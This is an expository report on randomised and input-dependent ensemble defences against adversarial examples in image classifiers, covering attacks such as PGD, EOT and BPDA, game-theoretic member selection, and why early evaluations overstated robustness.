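# Dynamic model selection and adaptive voting as defences for machine learning ensembles

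## Ensembles, attackers and the ways of combining members

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models, called members, and a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. For example, five image classifiers might each give a score to "cat", "dog" and eight other classes. The ensemble adds the five scores for each class and returns the class with the highest total. Engineers first built ensembles for accuracy, because members that err on different inputs can outvote each other's mistakes. Security researchers later tried using ensembles to defend against errors that attackers cause deliberately.

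Some of the ensembles that came out of this work change from one query to the next. A selector, which can be anything from a random number generator to a trained network, determines which members answer each query or how much each vote counts. These defences differ mostly in what the selector bases its choice on.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label. They found one for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one series of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about 51% of the time when random distortion made the digits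 almost unreadable to a person, but the much fainter changes found by the search reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Szegedy and colleagues called these inputs adversarial examples. The term now means an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The limit, written ε, is only meaningful together with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of all the changes together. A very common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The test would be pointless without some such limit because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial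 Attacks*, an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

The usual measure of a defence is its robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, defines this as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible, and for the usual norms it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, so in practice the term means accuracy under a stated attack at a stated perturbation limit. This figure is only an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack can lower it. A high robust accuracy can therefore come from a strong defence or from a weak attack. A certificate, which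 is a proof that no permitted perturbation of an input changes the prediction, bounds the true value from below.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which is now called transferability. Most arguments about ensembles depend on this property, because an ensemble would be no safer than a single model if every adversarial example transferred to all its members. In these early results, the rate of transfer varied widely between models. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% in a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, where larger random noise caused no errors. The rate was 87.1% between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting. A model of a different design, an autoencoder with a classifier on top, misclassified fewer than 3% of the examples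 made for either of the two networks with hidden layers.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters and of its defence. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the values drawn. This is the natural convention for ensembles that pick members at random.

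A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, and sometimes not even those. Such an attacker is still dangerous because adversarial examples can transfer between models. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it and sends them to the real target. Using 800 queries to label the substitute's training data, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Attackers who cannot send any queries can train on similar data of their own, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how they can improve their odds by attacking an ensemble of source models at once.

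In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) distinguish static attackers, who use existing methods without regard to any defence, from adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack against it. One defence they tested, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on three versions of a picture (the original, one with fewer colours and one with smoothing) and flags the picture as adversarial when the three answers disagree too much. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial from ordinary pictures against static attackers. But an adaptive attacker can look for a perturbation that also survives the colour reduction and the smoothing, and He and colleagues found that the combined detector was not much stronger than its strongest part. They also defeated an ensemble of specialist classifiers.

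Tests against adaptive attackers have since become normal, but they are not necessarily adequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including ensemble schemes. Almost all of the original papers included some adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the original papers.

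### Projected gradient descent

An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) recurs throughout this literature. It needs a loss function, whose value grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel's value would raise the loss.

Take a limit of 8, steps of size 2, and a pixel whose original value is 120. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, so the pixel might begin at 117. The attacker computes the gradient and moves the pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss, doing the same for all other pixels at once. Any pixel that has left its permitted range, here 112 to 128, goes back to the nearest edge; this is the projection. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats. With x for the original input, y for its true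 label, α for the step size and L for the loss, one step under the ℓ∞ norm is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

where Proj is the return to within ε of x. Attackers run anything from a handful of such steps to thousands.

Adversarial training turns this attack into a method of defence. The trainer attacks the model with PGD as it learns and adjusts its parameters θ to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write the whole procedure as one problem,

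min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The expectation E, taken over the data, is the adversarial risk: the expected error (measured here by the loss) when an attacker perturbs every input as harmfully as the limit allows.

Their CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a white-box PGD attack of seven steps and to 45.8% under one of twenty. When they instead ran the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the results, accuracy was 64.2%, and with a copy that had no adversarial training it was 86.0%. The network's measured robust accuracy therefore ranged from 45.8% to 86.0%, depending on which model the attacker could access and how many steps the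 attack took.

Adversarial training is still the standard against which other defences are measured. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on unperturbed images. On average, the models' accuracy on unperturbed images is 7.59 percentage points lower than that of conventionally trained models of the same or a closely related architecture. Ensembles are attractive partly because they might offer a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

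### One formula, four kinds of weight

A single expression covers the ensembles at issue:

F(x) = argmax over classes of Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the list of scores that member i gives to the classes for input x, wᵢ is its weight, and argmax picks the class with the largest total. If members vote instead of giving scores, fᵢ(x) has a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. If only one member answers, its weight is 1 and the other weights are 0. Choosing a member is therefore one way of weighting the votes, and the schemes differ in what the weights depend on.

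An ordinary ensemble weights its members the same way for every query, for example by giving each of M members a weight of 1/M. An attacker with white-box access can therefore treat the ensemble as one large model and apply PGD to it directly.

The weights may instead come from a random draw. In this report, a random ensemble answers each query with one member, choosing member i with fixed probability αᵢ. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) uses one variant, which draws k classifiers at random for each prediction and sums their class probabilities.

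The weights may also depend on time. The operator retires some members and brings in others on a schedule or after a certain number of queries. This is a form of moving target defence, which keeps changing the system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Between changes, the ensemble works like an ordinary one unless it also draws members at random.

Finally, the weights can be functions of the input, wᵢ(x). In input-dependent selection, the input determines which members produce the output. *SAGE* (2025), a system for intrusion detection in networks of connected devices, has a second-level learner that predicts which defence model will perform best on each sample. Adaptive voting, where the weights or the rounds of voting depend on the input or on the votes already cast, is also input-dependent, because the votes are functions of x.

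The attacker controls only the input, so it can influence the choice of member only if that choice depends on the input. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) require the random draw to be independent of the input x so that no adversary can tamper with the choice. Suppose an ensemble has two members, A and B, and a certain perturbation fools A but not B. If a fair coin picks the member, the ensemble errs half the time, and no change to the picture can alter the coin's odds. If the selector reads the picture, the attacker can search the perturbations that fool A for one that also leads the selector to pick A. If one exists, the ensemble errs every time on that altered picture. The selector may instead send the altered picture to B, as its designer intends.

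The same difference shows up in the gradient. When the weights depend on x, the product rule gives

∇ Σ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) ∇fᵢ(x) + Σ fᵢ(x) ∇wᵢ(x)

The first sum on the right is the familiar effect of the attacker changing the members' answers. The second is the effect of changing how much each member's answer counts, and it is zero when the weights are fixed, random or scheduled. In a hybrid scheme, such as a random draw whose probabilities depend on x, the attacker regains some of the control that the draw was meant to remove.

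### Gradient masking and two ways round it

PGD needs useful gradients, and dynamic ensembles tend not to provide them. If members are drawn at random, the attacker may compute a gradient for one member and then face another. If a selector makes an all-or-nothing choice, the weights jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary and are constant everywhere else, so the second sum above vanishes at almost every point, although the attacker could still cross the boundary. This is called gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the defence lacks useful gradients for finding them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

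The same authors list five symptoms, each a result that a properly working attack should not produce. For example, a one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack may do better than a white-box one. Perhaps the plainest symptom is that an attack with no effective limit on how much it changes the input still fails on some inputs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that kept 16% accuracy at a limit of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture altogether. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not capture every case and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

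The standard way to attack a randomised defence is to average over its randomness, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step of PGD, the attacker runs the defence n times with fresh random draws, computes the gradients g₁ to gₙ, and moves along their mean, (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, which estimates the gradient of the defence's expected output. If a random ensemble has only a few members, the attacker can skip the sampling, compute the gradient for every member and weight each by that member's probability αᵢ. How much the averaging matters seems to depend on how alike the members are. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), standard PGD without averaging found examples that worked on all members of a randomised ensemble when the members shared an architecture, but it could fail against a diverse ensemble.

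When a step has no useful gradient, the attacker can use a smooth substitute. Athalye and colleagues call their version backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the input forward through the real defence, so the loss is the true one, and uses a similar differentiable function only when computing the gradient backwards. For a filter that removes noise from a picture, the substitute can simply be the identity function, because the filter's output resembles its input. For an all-or-nothing selector, an obvious candidate is a soft version that gives every member some weight. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack typically needs more steps.

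*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how well these techniques work in combination. In that defence, the members are classifiers attached to different layers of one network. The system adds random noise and other distortions to the image, and an elaborate voting rule combines the members' scores. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. In an attack related to BPDA, the researchers then replaced the voting rule with a simple mean throughout, made adversarial examples against that easier model and transferred them to the real one, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss function reduced it to 11.3%. The sample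 was only 100 images, but sampling error could not explain a fall of fifty points. These are corrected figures, because a bug in the first version of the evaluation had produced perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

### Three hopes

Designers of changing ensembles rely on some combination of three hopes. One is that the attacker cannot know which member will make the prediction. Random draws and scheduled replacement are based on this idea, which only requires the selector to be unpredictable.

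Another hope is that no single perturbation fools all the members. Designers try to reduce transferability between members, and Dbouk and Shanbhag describe one method that pushes the members' gradients in different directions and another that stores members at different numerical precision. Both fixed and random ensembles depend on low transferability. A random ensemble's expected accuracy on a perturbed input is the sum of the probabilities αᵢ of drawing the members that still classify it correctly, which is zero if the perturbation fools them all.

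Input-dependent selection may still help, because a good selector could find a member that is still right. Suppose a perturbation fools three members out of five, and the three agree on the same wrong class. A plain majority vote fails, while a random ensemble that picks each member with equal probability is right 40% of the time and a perfect selector is always right. Real selectors are imperfect, so *SAGE* compares its learned selector with an oracle, with random choice and with the best single defence model applied to every input.

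## Choosing a member at random: what it can gain

A random ensemble draws one of its members f₁ to f_M for each query, with fixed probabilities α₁ to α_M, so the same picture may receive a different label each time. This makes the ensemble a randomised classifier, which *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines as a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels. An ordinary classifier is the special case where, for each input, one label has probability 1.

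For an input x with true label y, the expected accuracy is

Σ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x) = y}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. An attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible, but has to choose the perturbation δ before the draw takes place. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, accordingly write the adversarial risk of the ensemble as

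η(α) = E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} )

The loss here is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so robust accuracy is 1 − η. The maximum is outside the sum, so the attacker must use a single δ against all the members. If the attacker could see the draw first, it could choose a separate δ for each member, and the risk would be the weighted average of the members' own risks. Any gain a random ensemble makes over that average comes from the attacker having to choose δ before the member is drawn.

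### Two members and one attacker

In this example, two members, A and B, classify one picture. One permitted perturbation, δ₁, fools only A, and another, δ₂, fools only B. No permitted perturbation fools both. The table shows whether each member is right (1) or wrong (0).

| | δ₁ | δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

If the defender always uses A, the attacker always succeeds by sending δ₁, and δ₂ works the same way against B. Suppose the defender instead draws A with probability p and B otherwise. The ensemble is then right with probability 1 − p against δ₁ and p against δ₂, and an attacker who knows p sends whichever makes the ensemble less likely to be right. The defender's best choice is p = 1/2, which raises the expected accuracy from 0 to 0.5.

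Neither side of this game can settle on a fixed choice, because the other side always has a winning reply. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove the same for a game with infinitely many strategies. That game has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own) when the classifier and the attacker are both deterministic.

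The attacker can also commit first, to a random mixture of perturbations, and the defender then replies with the best classifier. In a two-perturbation example from *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020), if the attacker uses one perturbation with probability 0.2, the defender can choose a classifier that is right 80% of the time. If the attacker uses both equally often, the defender can do no better than 50%, the same value as in the table above. The paper also proves that an optimal random attack needs only a bounded number of fixed perturbations, although the verification problem as a whole is NP-hard.

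Now suppose that a third perturbation fools both members.

| | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker sends δ₃, the expected accuracy is 0 for every p, and the gain has disappeared.

A real test set contains both kinds of picture, along with some on which the attacker can fool only one member and some on which it can fool neither. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each member, but not both with the same perturbation. Let η₁ and η₂ be the two members' adversarial risks. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that choosing at random can have a lower adversarial risk than always using the better member exactly when s > |η₁ − η₂|. In that case, it is best to choose each member with probability 1/2, which gives a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − s)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better member.

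If two members have risks of 0.50 and 0.55 and the share s is 0.20, an even draw has a risk of 0.425, clearly better than the 0.50 of the better member alone. If s is only 0.04, an even draw has a risk of 0.505, slightly worse than the better member alone. A 70:30 draw is never the unique optimum, even when one member is clearly more robust, because the risk is a piecewise linear function of the probability of drawing a given member, and its slope can change only at 1/2.

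### MTDeep: setting the odds with honest users in mind

An operator also has honest users, who want the most accurate member. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, treat the choice of probabilities as a repeated Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game one side commits first and the other replies. Here the defender commits to the probabilities α, and the attacker can infer them by watching the system for long enough. The game is Bayesian because the defender knows only the proportion q of queries that come from attackers, not which ones they are. The defender chooses α to maximise

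(1 − q) · (accuracy on ordinary images) + q · (accuracy under the attacker's best reply)

When q is 0, the solution is to use the most accurate network every time. As q rises, mixing in others becomes worthwhile.

Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). The attacker could choose from three one-step gradient attacks with ε = 0.3, one for each network. The first three rows below give the researchers' accuracy figures in per cent, and the last two are calculated from them.

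| | Attack on CNN | Attack on MLP | Attack on HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| MLP | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| HRNN | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Uniform draw | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| MTDeep's draw at q = 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

If every query is an attack, MTDeep picks the CNN with probability 0.274, the MLP with 0.061 and the HRNN with 0.665. These probabilities make the three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing them. The ensemble misclassifies about 70% of the attacked digits, compared with 76% for a uniform draw and 88.4% for the CNN, the best single network.

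A second test used six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and attacked them with universal perturbations, each a fixed pattern that fools a given network on most images. When all queries were hostile, MTDeep reached 42% accuracy, while the best single network reached 22.2% against the pattern made for it. Choosing uniformly at random would have reached about 35% on the same payoffs, so most of the improvement comes from choosing at random and less from optimising the probabilities.

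The third test is harder to interpret. The researchers adversarially trained the three MNIST networks and added a stronger attack to the attacker's options. They report a misclassification rate of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the CNN alone. An optimal mixture cannot do worse than the CNN alone, because always choosing the CNN is one of the available mixtures. Solving the game from their payoffs gives about 16%, and a uniform draw gives about 23%, so the reported 24% is probably the rate for the uniform draw. The figures for the stronger attack also come from only 20 images.

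MTDeep relies on a property that Sengupta and colleagues call differential immunity. For each attack, they take the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which it fools the members, and divide this by the highest rate (adding 1 to both numbers to avoid division by zero). The ensemble's score is the smallest value over all attacks. A score near 1 means every attack fools some member far more than another. The ordinary MNIST networks scored only 0.29, despite their different designs, because the attack on the CNN fooled it 88.4% of the time and the other two about 64%.

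The attacker in these games has only a few options, each targeting a single network. The payoff table doesn't include perturbations built to fool several members together, such as δ₃ in the example above. The probabilities are therefore optimal only against the attacks in the table.

### GaME: mixing whole defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the attacker more options by letting it target any one member of the ensemble or any pair. In their framework, GaME, each member is a complete defence. The seven used on CIFAR-10 are two that apply random transformations to the image, two adversarially trained networks, two spiking networks (whose units communicate in pulses) and one that uses one network to attack each incoming image, then classifies the result with another.

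The researchers first checked how well the strongest attack on each defence transferred to the others. On average it fooled another defence only 21.62% of the time, which is what makes a mixture attractive. They then filled a payoff matrix R with the accuracy of every defence i against every attack a, using 800 adversarial examples per attack. The defender's probabilities come from a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

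maximise r, subject to Σ αᵢ Rᵢₐ ≥ r for every attack a

Here r is the mixture's guaranteed accuracy against any of the listed attacks. The team measured the actual accuracy on another 200 examples per attack.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45% | 11% |
| Uniform draw of one defence | 51.64% | 18.25% |
| GaME's draw of one defence | 56.37% | 22.36% |

On CIFAR-10 the solution assigns a probability of 0.27 to a spiking network whose own robust accuracy is 0%. An attack aimed at that network alone fools it every time, but most of the other defences still classify correctly, so the mixture scores about 63% by the paper's payoff matrix. Other attacks lower the mixture's accuracy further, and the spiking network is useful because it resists many of them.

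GaME also lets the defender draw a group of members and take a vote, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 63%. In another variant, the group can reject an image as adversarial when the vote is tied. This raised the score to 82.31%, but a rejection counts as a success for the defender, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 83%.

The attacks may have been too weak. When Rathbun and colleagues aimed their multi-model attack at three undefended networks together, the ensemble still classified 54.6% of the images correctly. One member, a spiking network, kept 45.5% accuracy, although an attack on that type of network alone had reduced accuracy to 1.6%. The researchers note that the attack does not scale well beyond two members, and the mixture GaME selected for CIFAR-10 has five.

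The payoff matrix also models a weaker attacker than the adversarial risk η does. Its entries are averages over the images, so the attacker must pick one attack for all of them, whereas in η the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image. In the journal version of the paper, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) partly correct this with a variant called Ada-GaME, in which the attacker knows the probabilities and keeps, for each image, the precomputed perturbation that works best against the mixture. Choosing the probabilities is still a convex problem, so a descent method can find the optimum.

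The journal version's main reported gains in robust accuracy over the best single defence are 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on Tiny ImageNet. Both are for the variant that rejects images, tested against attackers who do not adapt to each image. For the adaptive attacker, the researchers report the average of ordinary and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this was 76% for the optimised mixture with rejection and 57.55% for the best uniform mixture, which could not reject images. On Tiny ImageNet, a uniform mixture beat every optimised mixture that could not reject images. The researchers left single defences out of the adaptive comparison, so it does not show that mixing beat the best member.

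### How low the risk can go

Stronger attacks can keep lowering a measured accuracy, so it helps to know what randomisation could achieve at best. Dbouk and Shanbhag derive limits that depend only on the members' individual risks. With the risks sorted so that η₁ is the smallest and η_M the largest, every choice of probabilities satisfies

min over k of η_k/k ≤ η(α) ≤ η_M

The upper limit holds because one shared perturbation cannot do more damage than a separate one for each member. The risk is therefore at most the weighted average of the members' risks, which is at most the largest of them. By contrast, an ordinary ensemble that averages its members' scores can be less robust than its worst member. The lower limit holds because, on any input where some members are vulnerable, the attacker can always fool at least the vulnerable member most likely to be chosen.

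If three members have risks of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, the candidates for the floor are 0.45/1 = 0.45, 0.50/2 = 0.25 and 0.60/3 = 0.20, so no random ensemble of these members can have a risk below 0.20. A risk of 0.20 would mean a robust accuracy of 80%, compared with 55% for the best member alone. Only an equal draw can reach this floor. When each member has a probability of 1/3, the expected loss on an input is 1/3 for each member that the worst perturbation fools. The third member is vulnerable on 60% of inputs, which already brings the risk to 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20. The ensemble therefore reaches the floor only if two conditions hold. No perturbation may fool two members at once, since the loss on that input would be at least 2/3. The first two members may also be vulnerable only on inputs where the third is, since otherwise more than 60% of inputs would add to the risk.

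Leaving the image unchanged counts as a permitted perturbation, so the ban on shared perturbations also means that no two members may misclassify the same unmodified image. At the other extreme, for every input, one perturbation fools all the members that are vulnerable on it. The equal draw then has a risk of (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.60)/3 ≈ 0.517, and the operator would do better to use the first member alone, which has a risk of 0.45.

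Results from Dbouk and Shanbhag's method, BARRE, show where trained networks fall in this range. BARRE adversarially trains one member, then starts each new member from the previous one's parameters and trains it on adversarial examples made against the current random ensemble. It periodically recomputes the best probabilities for choosing each member. With a small network on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, one member had a robust accuracy of 41.99% and a random ensemble of five had 47.35%. If all five had the first member's risk of 0.58, the floor on the ensemble's risk would be about 0.12, or 88% robust accuracy. The measured gain was only about five points, and training five members independently from different starting parameters achieved 45.77%.

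The main argument for BARRE is that it saves computation. With a larger network, a random ensemble of four members reached 52.13%, almost the same as the 52.15% of an ordinary ensemble built by a leading method. The ordinary ensemble needs four times as much computation because it runs all four members on every query.

The lower limit also casts doubt on an early result. Pinot and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.55 under adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10 for their randomised defence, against 0.42 for adversarial training. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, that defence has two members, and the second has a risk of 1, so an attacker can fool it on every input. If the first member was about as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, its risk was at least 0.58. The lower limit on the pair's risk is then min(0.58, 1/2) = 0.50, which makes an accuracy of 0.55 impossible. Later attacks broke the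 defence.

### Whether a defender needs randomness at all

Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. The two theorems make different assumptions. If they applied to the same game, they would contradict each other, because the best deterministic classifier would do worse than some randomised classifier, which would itself do no better than some deterministic one.

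The argument for the deterministic side starts with p(x), the probability that the randomised classifier answers "yes". Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic rule that answers "yes" whenever p(x) exceeds t. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the attacker can push p(x) down to 0.3 but no further. The randomised classifier then errs 70% of the time, and the deterministic rule errs for thresholds from 0.3 up, which are 70% of the possible thresholds. The same reasoning works when the right answer is "no". Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic rules therefore have the same risk as the randomised classifier, so at least one of them is no worse.

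This is consistent with the gain from drawing A or B by coin toss, because the deterministic rule is usually neither A nor B. For two equally likely members, the thresholds produce only two rules, "yes if either member outputs yes" and "yes if both do". Suppose that every input is like the one in the first payoff table and that 60% of the right answers are "yes". The coin toss has a risk of 0.5. Under attack, the "either" rule is always right on the "yes" inputs, because no perturbation makes both members wrong, and always wrong on the others, so its risk is 0.4. Randomness therefore helps a defender who can only pick a member, but may be unnecessary if the defender can combine the members' answers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the larger set of deterministic classifiers needed for random ensembles and for defences that add noise. The "either" rule can take more computation than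 the coin toss, since it may have to run both members instead of one.

Pinot and colleagues also assume a different attacker, who incurs a penalty for altering an input. Suppose that the penalty equals 0.6 of the value of an error. An attack that always succeeds is then worthwhile, but one that succeeds half the time is not, so a coin toss can deter an attack that would be worthwhile against a fixed classifier. The threshold argument fails here because the attacker decides separately for each threshold whether to attack. If alterations within the limit carry no penalty, as in the standard tests, this advantage of randomness disappears.

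A defender can also make the classifier deterministic by fixing the random choices before deployment. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing them t times and always returning the majority vote over the t resulting versions. With high probability, the adversarial loss of this vote is closely related to that of the randomised classifier, provided that t grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. The vote helps on inputs where the randomised classifier is right clearly more than half the time, but it cannot preserve the 50% accuracy of the coin toss between A and B.

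Most of this theory concerns two classes, whereas image classifiers usually have ten or more. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study problems with more than two classes and discrete data distributions. They conclude that randomness can be crucial in this setting.

With three classes, choosing a label at random can be more robust than any deterministic rule. Suppose that pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox are equally likely, and that the attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurred image, with a different blurred image for each pair. A deterministic classifier has to give each blurred image one label, so it gets at least one picture of the pair wrong. It can therefore classify at most one of the three pictures correctly under every attack, and its robust accuracy is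 at most 1/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels is right half the time on every blurred image. The example needs a third class because, with only two, at least two of the pictures would share a label.

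## Why early tests overrated random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues used their theorem in favour of randomised classifiers to develop boosted adversarial training (BAT), a method that produces a two-member ensemble. The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. The trainer attacks it and trains the second member conventionally on the resulting adversarial examples, so the second learns to classify images that fool the first. In the published test, the ensemble used the first member with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2.

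That test looked careful. The attack took 100 steps, five times as many as the attack used in training, and it used the exact average of the two members' losses, so sampling error could not weaken it. The ensemble did better than a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the ensemble's robust accuracy was 40% and the single network's was 26%. The ensemble also did better against a different attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, this attack left the ensemble with 53% accuracy and the single network with 35%.

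In their 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag reproduced the gain using ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A single adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.66%. A BAT ensemble reached 61.10% without extra computation per query, because only one member runs. They then attacked the same ensemble with their own method, and its accuracy fell to 40.71%.

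### Attacking a classifier that is not in the ensemble

The original test used averaged PGD, meaning PGD on the members' average loss. The weakness of this attack is easiest to see with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and members whose boundaries are straight lines. Let wᵢ be the vector at right angles to member i's boundary, pointing to the side that the member labels +1. The gradient of the average loss is then

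g = −y Σ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

where y is the true label and λᵢ is the probability that member i currently gives to the wrong label. The sum is a single vector, and PGD would take exactly the same step against one linear classifier with that vector as its weights. The attacker is therefore attacking an averaged classifier, which is not a member and never answers a query. As the picture moves, the λᵢ change, so each step has a slightly different averaged classifier as its target.

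Suppose members A and B are equally likely to answer and both classify x correctly. Their boundaries are each 0.9 away from x, in directions 120 degrees apart, and the ℓ2 limit is 1.0. The average direction lies 60 degrees from each of these directions. Since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, a full step in the average direction moves x only 0.5 towards each boundary, which is less than the 0.9 needed to reach it.

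| Full step of length 1.0 | Advance towards A's boundary | Advance towards B's boundary | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the average direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Towards A's boundary | 1.0 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Towards B's boundary | −0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |

Starting from x, averaged PGD moves in the average direction and fools neither A nor B. An attacker who ignores B and moves toward A's boundary fools A, which halves the expected accuracy.

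A more thorough search for the highest average loss may not help. If each member's score is the distance from its boundary, the average cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) is 0.513 after the harmless step and 0.482 after the step that fools A, so the search would choose the harmless step. If the scores are five times steeper, the order reverses, with losses of 0.127 and 0.487. Even then, an attack that starts exactly at x moves in the average direction, because the two members have equally large gradients there, but a random start would usually send it towards one boundary.

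Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that averaged PGD can fail to find a permitted perturbation that fools a member of the ensemble, even when such a perturbation exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. They call such an attack inconsistent. In their proof, two members' decision boundaries lie on exactly opposite sides of the input, so the two gradients cancel and the attack never moves.

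Neural networks have curved boundaries, so this geometry only suggests what might go wrong with them, but the experiments fit it. Against the ResNet-20 ensemble, averaged PGD with one random start gave a robust accuracy of 62.80%. Ten random restarts gave 62.95%, even though restarting can only raise the average loss the attack achieves.

Ordinary PGD against just one of the two members lowers the ensemble's accuracy by at least ten points more than averaged PGD does. The mixture that scored best under averaged PGD gave the first member a probability of about 0.9. Ordinary PGD against that member alone leaves it correct on 45.66% of pictures. Even if the second member classified all of those altered pictures correctly, the ensemble's accuracy would be only 0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 100, or about 51%.

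The likely reason is that BAT's second member has 0% robust accuracy against attacks aimed at it. Once it is fooled, its λ is close to 1, so it keeps affecting the averaged gradient even though the attacker has nothing more to gain from it. The first member, which answers nine out of ten queries, may then have too little influence on the direction of the attack.

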